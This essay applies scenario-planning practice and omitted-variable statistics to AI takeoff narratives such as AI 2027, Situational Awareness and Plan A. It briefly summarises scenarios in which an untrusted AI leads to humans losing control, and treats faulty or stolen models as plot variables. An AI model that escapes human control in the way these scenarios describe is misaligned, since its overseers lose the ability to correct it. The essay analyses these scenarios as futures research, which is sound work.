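# Omitted variables in AI takeoff scenarios and what scenario-planning practice says about them

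## Scenario planning and AI takeoff narratives

In scenario planning, a small group prepares for an uncertain future by writing several stories of how the present could lead to different futures, spelling out the causes in each, and checking its plans against all of them. American military analysts and French government planners developed early versions in the 1950s, and the oil company Royal Dutch Shell brought the method into business in the 1970s.

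Since 2024, people who work on advanced AI have also been writing scenarios, mostly about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A takeoff narrative is a dated, step-by-step story of that period. Its authors can follow only a few factors. An omitted variable is a factor that affects the outcome but that the authors neither vary nor say they are holding fixed. Scenario planners have argued for decades over which factors belong in a story, and their founding case is Shell's work on oil before the 1973 crisis.

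### From Herman Kahn to Shell

In the 1950s, Herman Kahn, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that served the US military, used the word "scenario" for imagined accounts of how a nuclear war might start and unfold. He and Anthony Wiener later defined a scenario as a hypothetical chain of events that draws attention to causes and decision points, a definition that *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) still cites. Kahn left RAND in 1961, founded the Hudson Institute and offered companies the same kind of exercise. Shell was an early client, according to *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’* (Turnbull, 2022), a history that draws on the papers of Pierre Wack, who became the best-known planner on Shell's scenario team.

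Wack and his colleague Ted Newland took part in a 1967 Hudson exercise that looked ahead to the year 2000. *Ghost in a Shell* (Andersson, 2021) draws on Shell's scenario archive to describe the exercise's two worlds. One was a "standard" world of free trade and steady growth, which Shell renamed the Belle Epoque. In the other, the "world of internal contradictions", oil supply tightened for political reasons, governments regulated the industry and the big oil companies declined.

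Meanwhile, Gaston Berger, Bertrand de Jouvenel and others had built a French tradition. *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013), a history by a former Shell scenario planner and a former Shell executive, contrasts it with the American school. The Americans attached probabilities to outcomes, while the French cared more about what ought to happen. Newland and Wack instead asked first of all that a scenario be plausible, meaning that it could happen given what people know.

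### What the Shell team varied

Shell already had a forecasting system, the Unified Planning Machinery, which projected its business six years ahead by assuming that existing trends would continue. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) describes how the company developed scenario planning through a series of attempts, several of which failed.

In 1970 Wack, still at Shell's French subsidiary, tried the method on two questions: whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce, and whether France would liberalise its oil market. Two possible answers to each gave four scenarios. Gas supply and French regulation were the drivers, meaning the factors whose course separates one future from another. Wack was disappointed because crossing two obvious uncertainties gave managers a set of simplistic strategies that contradicted one another.

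The group-wide set of 1971 had four scenarios. The first continued the company's existing outlook with no surprises. In the second, the governments of oil-producing countries tripled their tax take and growth slowed. In the third, the economy grew at half the expected rate. In the fourth, coal and nuclear power took business from oil. Top management's reaction was, in effect, "so what?" The numbers were in order, but nobody could act on them.

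Wack's team then stopped varying totals and studied the decision-makers. For each oil exporter, they asked how large its reserves were and how much extra revenue it could usefully spend at home. No country had both ample reserves and ample use for the money. Saudi Arabia could pump far more, but the extra revenue would only go into bank deposits and lose value to inflation. Among importers, American natural gas output had levelled off, nuclear plants were late, and Japan's oil demand was growing by about 20% a year. Importers would need much more oil just as the exporters best able to supply it lost their reason to increase production.

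Wack used the term "predetermined element" for something already under way, or almost certain to happen, whose consequences have yet to unfold. His example was a heavy monsoon on the upper Ganges. Anyone who knows that the rain has fallen knows that the river will rise at Rishikesh within two days and at Benares several days later. A predetermined element appears in every scenario of a set. A critical uncertainty, by contrast, is a very important driver that could still go either way.

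The September 1972 set had two families. In the A family, an oil supply disruption arrived in 1975, when a price agreement between the companies and the exporters was due for renegotiation, and the three versions differed in whether private enterprise, governments or nobody dealt with it. The B family, in which there was enough energy, was meant to show managers how much had to go right for business as usual to continue. One B scenario needed what the team called three miracles: huge oil finds in every region at once, exporters happy to drain their reserves for other people's benefit, and no war or accident in a system without spare capacity.

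By 1973 Wack's team at Shell had concluded that the disruption was predetermined. They were still uncertain about when it would come, how high prices would go, and whether each government would respond with market prices or controls. Two "phantom" scenarios delayed the shock by five and fifteen years, but the team presented them as illusions, useful for measuring how much Shell would regret preparing too early. In these celebrated scenarios, the planners had settled on one answer to the most important question, whether the shock would come, unlike the textbook planners who refuse to choose between futures.

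### The record and the legend of 1973

After Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973, Arab producers cut output and embargoed some buyers, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled. In an anniversary book, Shell (2013) recalls that its decision makers were "mentally prepared for the worst because they had already imagined it." The business magazine strategy+business credits scenario planning with alerting Shell's directors in advance to the price shocks of 1973 and 1979, the oil collapse of 1986, the fall of the Soviet Union and the rise of Muslim radicalism.

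The record supports a narrower claim, that Wack's team got the direction of oil prices right before most experts did. Madureira (2014) compared the expectations of Western governments and companies on the eve of the shock. Even on cautious assumptions, they forecast a 1985 price of $3 to $4.50 a barrel in 1971 prices; after the shocks of 1973 and 1979, the actual figure was about $10. Madureira names three people who came close: Wack, Newland and the American official James Akins. Other oil companies also warned governments of shortages, as Turnbull notes, and BP had foreseen supply constraints in a 1967 study.

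The team did not foresee the trigger or the date. The disruption it described came in 1975, about two years late, and grew out of exporters' economic interests. Wack's account mentions war as one of the accidents that a system without slack could not absorb, but no scenario is built around a war. How much that omission matters depends on what caused the shock, for which Madureira sets out three rival explanations. Some economists think the market was so tight that prices would have jumped anyway, in which case Shell left out only the trigger. If the aims of Egypt's and Saudi Arabia's rulers drove events, as the political and military explanation holds, Shell's planners missed a main cause. The third explanation stresses exporters' new control over their own oil and their wish to conserve it, which the team had analysed in detail.

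The scenarios also changed Shell less than the popular story suggests. Wack estimated that in the months after the 1972 presentations, no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres were acting on them, and that the October 1973 embargo convinced the remaining doubters. The historian Bretton Fosbrook has questioned whether the scenarios affected Shell's operations at all, and attributes Wack's reputation largely to later self-promotion. Turnbull accepts much of that but finds evidence in Wack's papers that the scenarios did influence the company. Much of the familiar story comes from an article Wack wrote twelve years afterwards, so his admission that the scenarios had limited effect is probably its most trustworthy part.

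### What planners ask of a scenario

Abdelwahed and colleagues list the criteria that planners commonly apply. Each scenario should be plausible, though not necessarily likely. It should be internally consistent, which rules out a story in which a cartel keeps enforcing an embargo after the cartel has collapsed. It should also be relevant to a decision the audience faces and challenge what the audience expects. The set must also be differentiated, meaning that its scenarios differ in structure rather than varying one base case. For this reason, Wack dismissed exercises that put oil at $20 a barrel in one story and $40 in another.

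Making scenarios more challenging can make them less relevant to the people who use them. In the 1980s, Shell's managers largely ignored its scenarios of global growth and power shifts, and Wilkinson and Kupers report complaints that the team had stopped listening to executives and had drifted too far from the energy business. Wack compared the job to feeding a goldfish, where the bread has to be in front of the fish but within its reach. The number of scenarios also affects how managers use them. Shell began with six or seven, then moved to three, but found that managers picked the middle one as their best guess. From 1989, two became the norm.

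### Scenarios and forecasts

A forecast states what will happen, or how likely it is, and can later be scored against what happened. Wack argued that forecasts are dangerous because they are right fairly often, yet they assume tomorrow will resemble today and so fail at turning points. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast from five prominent forecasters predicted that the US economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%.

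A scenario describes a future that could happen, so the Belle Epoque scenario is not a mistake if that future never arrives. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) states that scenarios "are not projections, predictions, or preferences." *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes current practice as using a small set of contrasting futures to help leaders decide and learn, without trying to predict. Because scenarios are not predictions, it is hard to say what would count as a bad one once the future has arrived.

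### Three takeoff narratives

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. It is more an argument than a story, but it sets out a dated sequence of events. Aschenbrenner extrapolated the growth of computing power and the improvement of algorithms, and projected human-level AI by about 2027. In his account, automated researchers would then compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less, and the US government would be drawn into running the effort, in competition with China.

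The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it readable. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses its AIs to speed up its research while a Chinese rival tries to catch up. The team wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They first finished a "race" ending, in which development continues and humans lose control. They then added a "slowdown" ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises.

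*AI 2027* presents its scenario as a best guess and states its goal as "predictive accuracy". It warns that the forecast is less certain after 2026, and that progress from AIs that can mostly do a research engineer's job to AIs that surpass humans at everything could be up to about five times faster or slower than in the story. A note added in November 2025 explains that 2027 was the forecasters' single most likely year for human-level AI, and that their medians were somewhat later. Kokotajlo (2025), introducing the scenario on an online forum, hoped only that it would "rhyme with reality" enough to help people prepare.

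In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, which recommends a course of action. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this plausible enough to aim for but does not claim that it will happen. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), calls it a wish list. There are also mini-scenarios for alternatives, including a stricter Plan S, but Kokotajlo told readers in a discussion of the new scenario that these were less detailed and trailed off without a definite outcome.

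### One path or several

Some groups have applied scenario planning to AI. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), combines six critical uncertainties into five contrasting narratives. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* also has five scenarios, each with two endings. The scenarios differ mainly in whether AI-automated research brings rapid growth in capability or progress levels off, and in whether one dominant actor or many control development. Both reports present rival scenarios, which are alternatives to each other based on different driver values. A response scenario answers someone else's published scenario, usually by adding or changing a factor. The AI Futures Project sought such responses and planned to award thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternatives to *AI 2027*.

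The two endings of *AI 2027* hardly make a differentiated set, since they share almost everything up to the point where they split. Scenarios in Shell's tradition are meant to be neither predictions nor preferences, but *AI 2027* is a prediction and *Plan A* is a preference, which puts them closer to Kahn's American school and the French school. One reason to commit to a single scenario is that working through it in full revealed connections that had been missed. Another is that concrete claims let others check later who was right. Planners who build sets of scenarios give up that check in order to prepare people for more than one future. Their method is also closer to prediction than they say, since it owes much of its fame to a future that Shell's team got largely right.

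The Centre for Future Generations treats the speed of AI research as one of two main drivers and allows for a plateau. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, the plot depends on accelerating research, as do both endings. A reader who takes the story as a prediction will find the slower possibilities only in the authors' notes.

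## When a missing variable is decisive

Every takeoff scenario leaves things out, so anyone can criticize one for an omission. Most omissions are harmless, but a few invalidate the scenario. Statisticians have the most exact account of how a missing variable affects a conclusion.

### Omitted-variable bias

Suppose that an outcome y depends on two factors, x and z:

y = bx + cz + error

The coefficient b is the change in y when x rises by one unit and z stays the same, and c is the equivalent for z. If an analyst has no data on z and fits a line to x and y alone, the slope of that line will on average be b + cd, where d is the average change in z that goes with a one-unit rise in x. The extra cd is the omitted-variable bias. The economist Scott Cunningham derives the b + cd result in lecture slides by replacing z with dx plus a remainder unrelated to x, then collecting the terms that multiply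 x.

In a hypothetical world with four AI labs, each doubling of computing power adds 2 points to a lab's test score, and every ten extra researchers add 3.

| Lab | Extra doublings of computing power (x) | Extra researchers, in tens (z) | Extra points (2x + 3z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 10 |

Labs A and B average 1.5 points, and labs C and D average 8.5. An analyst without staffing data would attribute the 7-point gap to two doublings of computing power, or 3.5 points per doubling. The true figure is 2, which we can see by comparing B and C, because they employ the same number of researchers. The extra 1.5 is cd, where c is 3 and d is 0.5, because labs with two more doublings have on average ten more researchers. If the labs with the most computing power had employed fewer people, so that d was −1, the estimate would have been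 2 − 3 = −1, and computing power would have looked harmful.

According to the course notes *OVB derivation*, omitting a variable causes bias only if that variable is correlated with both the outcome and at least one included variable. If staffing were unrelated to computing power, the analyst would get the right answer without counting researchers.

Analysts usually can't measure z, so many now calculate how strong a missing variable would have to be to overturn their result. In the example, with d still at 0.5, ten researchers would have to add 7 points rather than 3 to account for the whole 3.5. *Making sense of sensitivity* (Cinelli and Hazlett, 2020) supplied the standard tools for this, including the robustness value, which is the minimum strength that a missing variable equally associated with x and y would need to bring the estimate down to zero. *Sensitivity Analysis for Survey Weights*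 (2022) uses the term "killer confounder" for a missing factor strong enough to overturn a result.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A story has no coefficients to bias, but it follows a single path. An analyst fits a regression to many cases, so factors unrelated to the variable being studied push some outcomes up and others down, and roughly cancel. For example, an earthquake that wrecks the main chip factories is unrelated to how quickly a lab automates its research, so omitting it from a regression would not bias the estimated effect of automation. In a story about one AI race, the same earthquake could end the race.

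Omitting a variable can also do little harm. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) considered job losses for its AI scenarios but left them out of its core factors because they depend largely on how autonomously AI systems can work, which other factors partly capture. A close link to an included variable makes an omission dangerous in a regression, but in a scenario it can mean that the omitted variable is already accounted for.

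The simple equation also assumes that z adds its own amount without changing the effect of x. In a scenario, a missing factor can change the effects of the included ones. More computing power matters a great deal if labs may use it freely, and very little if governments have frozen large training runs. Statisticians call a factor that changes another's effect a moderator. *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* (2026) provides a way to calculate how strong an unobserved moderator would have to be before a result from one group of people stopped holding for another. This is closer to the problem with scenarios, and even without an equation, we can still ask how strong a missing factor would have to be to change a scenario's conclusion.

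### A definition

*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993), a RAND report for the US Army, applied similar reasoning to plans. It calls an assumption important if its negation would significantly change an organisation's plans, and vulnerable if a plausible event could break it within the planning horizon, the furthest date that the planners consider. The Army assumed that it would fight alongside other countries' forces, and spent heavily on preparing to do so. This assumption was unimportant in the report's sense, because the Army's operations would stay the same if it had to fight alone on some occasion. The assumption that its long-range weapons would be effective was important, because the whole concept would be in trouble if they weren't. Dewar's 2002 book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, uses the phrase "load-bearing, vulnerable assumptions".

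A variable is decisive in a scenario if some plausible value of it would change the ending or the decision the scenario supports.

In an invented scenario, a leading lab is nine months ahead of its only rival. It stops for six months to repair faults in its AI, is still three months ahead, and builds a superintelligence that humans control. The scenario leaves out theft, but a spy who copied the lab's latest model could shorten its lead. The ending would stand if the theft shortened the lead by less than three months, but with a greater loss the rival would build superintelligence first, with faults nobody had repaired. Theft is therefore decisive if a plausible theft could shorten the lead by more than three months.

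One plausible value is enough to make a missing variable decisive, so theft can be decisive even if it is unlikely, and a scenario that omits a decisive variable may still come true. Scenario planners' critical uncertainties are a narrower class, because they must be very uncertain as well as important. A factor that will very probably stay the same can be decisive, but it would not count as a critical uncertainty.

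The definition requires a rule for what counts as a different ending, because if every changed detail made a new ending, every variable would be decisive. The invented story has two endings, one where humans keep control and one where they lose it. A fair test must also let the rest of the story respond to the change. For example, a lab that discovered the theft might cut its repairs short.

Testing variables one at a time can miss those that are decisive only in combination. Suppose a theft would delay the leader by two months and a fire in its data centre by another two, and only the combined delay would change the ending. Convergence Analysis, a group that researches AI strategy, warns about such effects in a guide to scenario planning. It cites legal scholars whose five factors for judging EU competition law yielded 486 combinations. That was too many to work through, so the scholars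 assessed the factors mostly one by one.

### What does not count as omission

A variable can be decisive without being missing, and critics often say "you left out X" when they mean something else. The table shows five ways to handle theft in the invented story.

| What the authors did | In the story | What a critic can ask |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted it | The lead holds, and theft never comes up | Would a plausible theft change the ending? |
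| Fixed it | A note reads "we assume that nobody steals the model" | Is that safe to assume until the story ends? |
| Merged actors | One "rival" stands for three labs, only one of which has skilled spies | Does splitting them change the ending? |
| Gave it the wrong value | A theft costs the leader one month | What evidence suggests that it would cost five? |
| Put it outside the scope | The story covers wages after superintelligence and excludes security | Would theft change what happens to wages? |

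When authors state a fixed condition, readers know what to challenge. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) publishes baseline assumptions with its scenarios, such as a hard ceiling on AI capabilities once developers have used up the internet's high-quality data. When a scenario lacks powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download, CFG explains why. A stated assumption may still be decisive, in which case critics can object that the scenario rests on a fragile premise.

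A scenario omits a variable when it holds a factor constant without saying so, and authors often do this without noticing. Dewar and colleagues found 23 assumptions underlying the Army's draft doctrine, eight of them implicit. The planners had not recognised, for example, their assumption that American long-range weapons would at least match any enemy's. They had suppressed another assumption, that a separate army would still exist in fifteen years. In a published sample of nine assumptions, the RAND team judged only the implicit ones arguably important.

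Merged actors are harder to classify. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* has a single Chinese collective led by the fictional company DeepCent, but the merger is part of the plot. China's leader nationalises AI research, and the best researchers join DeepCent over the following year, so a reader can dispute the merger as a prediction. Referring only to "China" throughout would have hidden any disagreement among Chinese labs, and a critic who split the labs apart might have found an omitted variable in how they behave towards one another.

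A scenario that gives a variable the wrong value has not omitted it. A critic who expects a slower takeoff than the one in *AI 2027* is therefore disputing an estimate, which calls for better evidence rather than a new plot. A scenario can limit which outcomes it describes, but it still has to include the factors that cause them. CFG deliberately left out detailed changes in particular industries, which is reasonable for scenarios about AI capabilities and geopolitics unless layoffs in one industry could cause a public backlash strong enough to stop the training of large models.

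### Four awkward cases

If a shortage of transformers delayed both labs in the invented story by a year, the date would change but the ending would not, so for most readers the shortage is not decisive. It could be decisive for a funder considering whether to pay for safety research that needs one more year to finish. Larsen (2026) also separates dates from endings in *Plan A*, a post written the day after the AI Futures Project published its scenario of the same name. In the scenario, a consortium quickly becomes confident in its protections against the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, and resumes scaling in January 2030. Larsen writes that this date "isn't loadbearing" because the consortium could stay paused until it was confident. Larsen calls it "somewhat loadbearing" that people can eventually agree on whether such theft is possible.

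Other variables matter to one reader and not to another. Suppose it is uncertain whether outsiders can verify that the leading lab has paused. The lab will pause either way, so the answer doesn't affect its plans, but a regulator choosing between written reports and resident inspectors needs to know. A critic who calls a variable decisive should therefore name the decision it affects. Convergence Analysis adds that one actor may control what another must take as given. For example, the lab that built a model chooses whether to publish its weights, while almost everyone else has to plan without knowing what the lab will do.

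Suppose the leading lab and its rival both depend on chips from Taiwan, only the rival could fall back on factories at home, and the scenario omits the risk of war. A blockade would wipe out the leader's advantage. Peace has held for decades, and leaving out a blockade is easier to justify in a scenario that covers eighteen months than in one that covers fifteen years. Dewar and colleagues write, "Without a planning time horizon, every assumption is vulnerable." The relevant range is every value the variable could plausibly take before the scenario ends, however steady it looks now.

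The last case is a variable that nobody has thought of. Both labs might rely on the same free software, which contains a flaw that anyone could have found by reading the code. That flaw was decisive all along, even though the authors did not know about it. But suppose that physicists later discover an effect that ruins a whole generation of chips. Nothing known when the authors wrote suggested that this could happen, so it was not plausible in the planners' sense. The effect would explain why the story failed, but it was not a decisive omission.

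### Does every story omit nearly everything?

Every scenario leaves out most of the world, so pointing out an omission tells readers something about a particular scenario only if the charge is limited to decisive omissions and few omissions qualify. In practice, few seem to. Dewar and colleagues advise planners whose list of important assumptions is too long to require a larger change of plan before an assumption counts. They also urge planners to include doubtful assumptions at first, because the judgments that an organisation has come to treat as facts are the ones most likely to hurt it. CFG began with 25 factors that could alter major decisions and kept nine after setting aside those that worked mainly through the others.

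Almost any event could arguably change a scenario's ending. If the leading lab's chief executive misses a flight, the board might vote without her, and there would be no pause. Strictly, the missed flight passes the test, but the variable worth naming is the ending's dependence on one person being in the room, since it would matter just as much if she fell ill.

The critic should also have to write out the steps from the changed value to the new ending. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* traces these steps for a law that would make developers strictly liable for harm. Such a law no longer affects what happens in *AI 2027* by the time OpenBrain must either press on with an AI it can't trust or hand the lead to China. It might matter in a scenario where courts still work and the main danger is criminals misusing AI. For measures that make only a small difference, the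 group suggests finding a scenario in which they matter and asking how far one had to "contort the mainline scenario into a pretzel" to get there.

However, *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) notes that data alone can never refute the assumption that omitted-variable bias is zero. Data alone can't confirm it either, and rereading a story can't establish that it lacks a decisive omission. Authors can show only that particular candidate variables fail the test.

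### Judgment about what is plausible

The definition separates two questions that critics and authors tend to argue about at once: what value of the missing variable would change the conclusion, and whether that value is plausible. The second is a matter of judgment. CFG concedes that judgments of plausibility vary from person to person, and it consulted 20 outside experts partly to expose its own blind spots. HM Treasury, in *The Green Book 2026* (2026), handles the two questions separately for public spending. Officials calculate a switching value, the value at which a proposal stops being worth the money. For benefits that they can't price, they work out how large the benefit would have to be and then explain, from past evidence, whether that is likely. In the invented story, the switching value is a loss of three months from the theft. An author and a critic can agree on that number and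 still disagree about whether spies could cause a loss that large.

Statisticians have the same difficulty with their own thresholds. *Sensitivity Analysis for Survey Weights* gives the example of a Michigan survey in which an omitted variable would have to explain 11% of the variation in both the outcome and the ideal weights to change the conclusion, and notes that it is hard to say whether this is plausible. Researchers often deal with this by comparing the missing variable with one they have measured. In an example in the 2026 paper on randomised trials, an unobserved moderator would have to be twice as strong as age to reverse the result. *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026) recommends such comparisons because researchers may be able to judge a variable's relative importance even when they can't judge its absolute size.

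A similar comparison is possible for a scenario. The AI Futures Project already allows for a takeoff several times slower than the one in *AI 2027*. If a power shortage that halved the pace would change the ending, the group can't dismiss the slowdown as implausibly large, though it could doubt that the shortage would happen. The comparison still requires judgment because there are many ways to define relative importance and, as *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* points out, each leads to a different check.

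Insiders' judgment can also fail. Dewar and colleagues warn that technologists tend to underestimate how quickly things can change. They cite the Swiss watchmakers, who built the first digital watch, dismissed it as a curiosity with little to do with their trade, and lost their dominance of the market to Japan.

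## How scenario planners choose drivers

When scenario planners omit a decisive variable, they usually do so unintentionally, between the first brainstorm and the finished story. Intuitive logics, the most widely used scenario method, grew out of Shell's practice. A group picks drivers by discussion and writes a story for each combination of their values. Wright, Bradfield and Cairns, in *Evaluation of some of the recent enhancements of the “Intuitive Logics” method*, divide the standard version into eight stages, and a variable can drop out at almost any of them.

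### One variable's path through the eight stages

Suppose a regional government wants scenarios for the data centres that AI companies hope to build there by 2035. The centres would draw cooling water from a river, and a long drought would shut half of them. The planners don't yet know that water is decisive.

In stage 1 the planners define the issue and the timescale. If they define the issue as "electricity and jobs", nobody will feel invited to mention the river. A three-year timescale would also hide the risk of a severe drought, which is much less likely in three years than in ten.

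In stage 2, team members list driving forces, first individually and then as a group, usually on sticky notes. In an example from Wright and colleagues, the notes included "Extent of cooperation of local government officials" and "Rate of change/obsolescence of IT systems". Bradfield, Derbyshire and Wright report in *The Critical Role of History in Scenario Thinking* that teams often list more than 200 forces. Facilitators widen the search with checklists such as PESTEL (political, economic, social, technological, environmental and legal). A team will still leave out water if everyone takes "environmental" to mean carbon emissions.

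In stage 3, clustering, the group sorts related forces into clusters and names each one. In an example from Wright and colleagues, eight forces, including interest rates, zoning, buy-to-rent demand and cheap brownfield sites, become "level of growth in inner city housing". From then on the group discusses the label, and interest rates no longer appear separately, even though higher rates would also make it more expensive for the city to build roads and schools. In the data-centre exercise, drought might join noise limits and carbon targets under "environmental constraints", even though the government could relax noise limits in the driest year on record.

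In its 2023 AI scenarios, the British government's science office, GO-Science, treated job losses as part of a driver about how widely people use AI. After peer review, it made labour displacement a separate driver in the 2026 set, since the spread of AI and its effect on jobs are different questions.

In stage 4 the planners choose two extreme but plausible outcomes for each cluster. For "environmental constraints", these might be "strict" and "relaxed". Both are government choices, so the cluster no longer covers a drought.

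A driver with only two outcomes can also hide a third. For each future it considered, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) recorded whether the leading American developer was less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. The literal answer would be yes whether the Americans led by six months or a Chinese developer led by two years. CFG also assumed that a yes ruled out a clear front-runner unless countries had signed an AI agreement. Taken literally, the two rules exclude every future in which China has a long lead and there is no agreement.

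In stage 5, the group ranks the clusters by placing each on a chart of impact against predictability, then selects the two that best combine high impact with low predictability. The group may leave out water for either of two reasons. They may rate its impact as low because it is a tiny share of a data centre's costs, or treat a river's flow as certain because it has run high for thirty years.

The second mistake, treating an uncertain driver as predetermined, is more serious. Planners give a predetermined element the same value in every scenario, which is right for a flood downstream when the monsoon rain has already fallen upstream. If they are wrong about the element, every scenario contains the same error, and comparing the scenarios will not reveal it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review of forecasts of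 AI that can do most economically valuable work, largely assumes that investment and improvement will continue. It notes that AI has been through "winters" of stalled research and that another is plausible, but it doesn't develop that scenario. Because the review states its assumption, readers who expect a winter can tell where it stops being useful.

Even if the group gets both ratings right, water might rank third, behind demand for AI and the price of electricity. Only the top two clusters go on to stage 6, where the group defines extreme outcomes for each and crosses them to make a 2×2 matrix.

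The group sketches each of the four scenarios in stage 7, and in stage 8 smaller teams write them up, with events, their order and the reasons for them. A dropped variable can return here as a detail. The team writing about expensive electricity might add a drought because it suits a gloomy story, while the other teams don't think of it. A reader of all four would then see drought only where electricity is expensive and, as with omitted-variable bias in data, might wrongly conclude that a region with cheap electricity can ignore the river.

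### Four stories out of 512

If each of n drivers can take two values, there are 2^n combinations. Two drivers give 4, five give 32, nine give 512 and twenty give more than a million. A 2×2 matrix includes only four combinations, however many drivers the group started with.

CFG, for example, ended up with nine drivers. A matrix would use two of them, which can be chosen in 36 ways (9 × 8 ÷ 2), and each pair would produce a different set of stories. If each of the other seven drivers could take two values, they could combine in 2^7, or 128, ways within each quadrant, and the story for that quadrant would describe one of those combinations.

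Defenders of the matrix can reply that most of those 128 are minor variations of one another. If electricity is cheap and demand for AI is high, then construction jobs, land prices and tax revenue largely follow. Four stories leave out little when the two axes drive most of the other variables, but they leave out a lot when a third driver, such as rainfall, varies independently of both. None of the eight stages tests which is the case, because the group ranks clusters one at a time.

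The matrix is also harder to interpret than it looks. In *Rethinking the 2×2 scenario method*, Ramirez and Wilkinson (2014) found that planners trained in the same tradition understand it in two distinct ways, which they call "grid or frames". They describe the advantages and drawbacks of both and urge planners to choose explicitly, since many don't realise there is a choice. Wilkinson once worked on Shell's scenarios, so the criticism comes from inside the tradition.

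Two people could interpret the same scenario matrix differently, for example when an axis has "cheap electricity" at one end and "expensive electricity" at the other. If the axis is a scale, a moderately expensive future falls near the middle, and somebody has to decide which story covers it. If the ends are names for two kinds of world, there is no middle, and a drought that raises prices a little doesn't change which world the region is in.

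### Where the list comes from

The matrix can discard only what somebody has listed, and several critics think that the listing itself is skewed.

Derbyshire and Wright (2017), in *Augmenting the Intuitive Logics scenario planning method for a more comprehensive analysis*, argue that the standard approach in practice concentrates too much on what Aristotle called the efficient cause, the event or agent that sets a change going. Aristotle also recognised material, formal and final causes. If a region's data centres shut, the efficient cause might be an official's order to cut off their water. The material cause, what the thing is made of, would include cooling equipment that evaporates river water. The formal cause, its structure, would include a law that gives farmers first claim on the river. The final cause is the purpose, perhaps to save the harvest before an election. Working through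 all four causes would probably lead a planning group to consider the river, the water law and the farmers, whereas a group that lists only triggers would write down "government intervention".

In intuitive logics, scenario writers reason forward from causes to effects, which is easy. Wright and colleagues warn that the resulting stories tend to be plausible but unsurprising, because people build them from familiar causal models rooted in the past and in current media coverage. They describe an alternative called "backwards logic", which George Wright and Paul Goodwin proposed in 2009. Planners begin with the organisation's objectives, imagine extreme success and extreme failure for each, and work back to possible causes. They then try to make the extremes more extreme, and if they can't, they must write down why.

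For the regional government, one objective might be tax revenue from the data centres, and an extreme failure might be that half of them close. A participant asked to explain the closures is more likely to think of the river than one asked to name forces affecting the region. Someone in the group still has to know how data centres are cooled.

Bradfield, Derbyshire and Wright argue that the method uses too little history and that checklists such as PESTEL favour whatever is salient now. History enters mainly through the predetermined elements, the parts of the past that planners expect to continue, and past surprises hardly come up. They would add a research phase to stages 2 and 3, in which the group identifies the major turning points in the history of the organisation or region, finds out what people expected at the time, works out why they were wrong, and considers what the present would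 look like if they had been right. A regional government that did this might learn that its predecessors had once rationed water.

Bradfield and colleagues respond to the futures researcher Patrick van der Duin, who argues that history is not a reliable predictor, because nothing happens twice under the same conditions, and that we therefore cannot learn from it. They agree about prediction but say it is the wrong test. They look to the past for clues about which kinds of cause operate in a given setting. They concede that historians choose their evidence, that interpretations shift with the times, and that business leaders have often drawn the wrong lessons. They consider disagreement about the past helpful because it reveals why people in the same organisation expect different futures.

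History is more useful for finding drivers than for ranking them. A false lead from history wastes an afternoon of the group's time. But if planners use a disputed reading of the past to decide that a factor is certain, or that it barely matters, their scenarios will depend on that reading.

AI scenario writers have been wary of history for a different reason. CFG thinks the speed of AI progress, and the prospect of AI improving itself, limit the use of historical analogies. Sarma and colleagues also think analogies have limited value for something unprecedented. These are plausible objections to claims such as "AI will spread the way electricity did". They are weaker objections to Bradfield and colleagues' proposal, since AI has its own record of wrong expectations, including the winters. At least one workshop has tried to use history. RAND (2025) describes the June 2024 event, held with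 the Long Run Institute, which combined the study of history with backcasting, where participants imagine a desirable future and work out the steps that could lead there.

### Checking every combination

Groups that want more than two axes can list every combination of driver values and discard those that make no sense. Planners call this morphological analysis, and both CFG and GO-Science used it. Planners usually check values in pairs. If two values cannot occur together, they discard every combination containing both.

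Each excluded pair removes a quarter of all the combinations, so one doubtful judgment has a large effect. CFG ruled out a government-backed AI race between the United States and China in which AI does not automate its own research, because it judged that governments would not otherwise make AI a top security priority. That rule removed 128 of the 512 combinations. In GO-Science's Open Frontier scenario, AI progress slows after 2028 because geopolitical conflict disrupts supply chains. This isn't an arms race by CFG's definition, but here conflict affects AI progress, whereas CFG reasoned that AI progress affects whether governments race. A rule about which values can coexist is poorly suited to distinguishing these two directions of causation.

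Cross-impact balance analysis, which Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle of the University of Stuttgart published in 2006, takes the direction of influence into account. Analysts list the drivers and the values each can take, then judge how strongly each value of one driver pushes the other drivers towards each of their values, usually on a scale from −3 to +3. For every combination of values, they add up the pushes on each driver. A combination is consistent if no driver is pushed more strongly towards another value than towards the one it has.

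This example has three drivers with two values each: AI progress is fast or slow, the great powers are rivals or cooperate, and safety rules are strict or loose. In the table below, which uses invented numbers, a positive number means a push towards the value at the top of the column, and a negative number of the same size means an equal push towards the opposite value.

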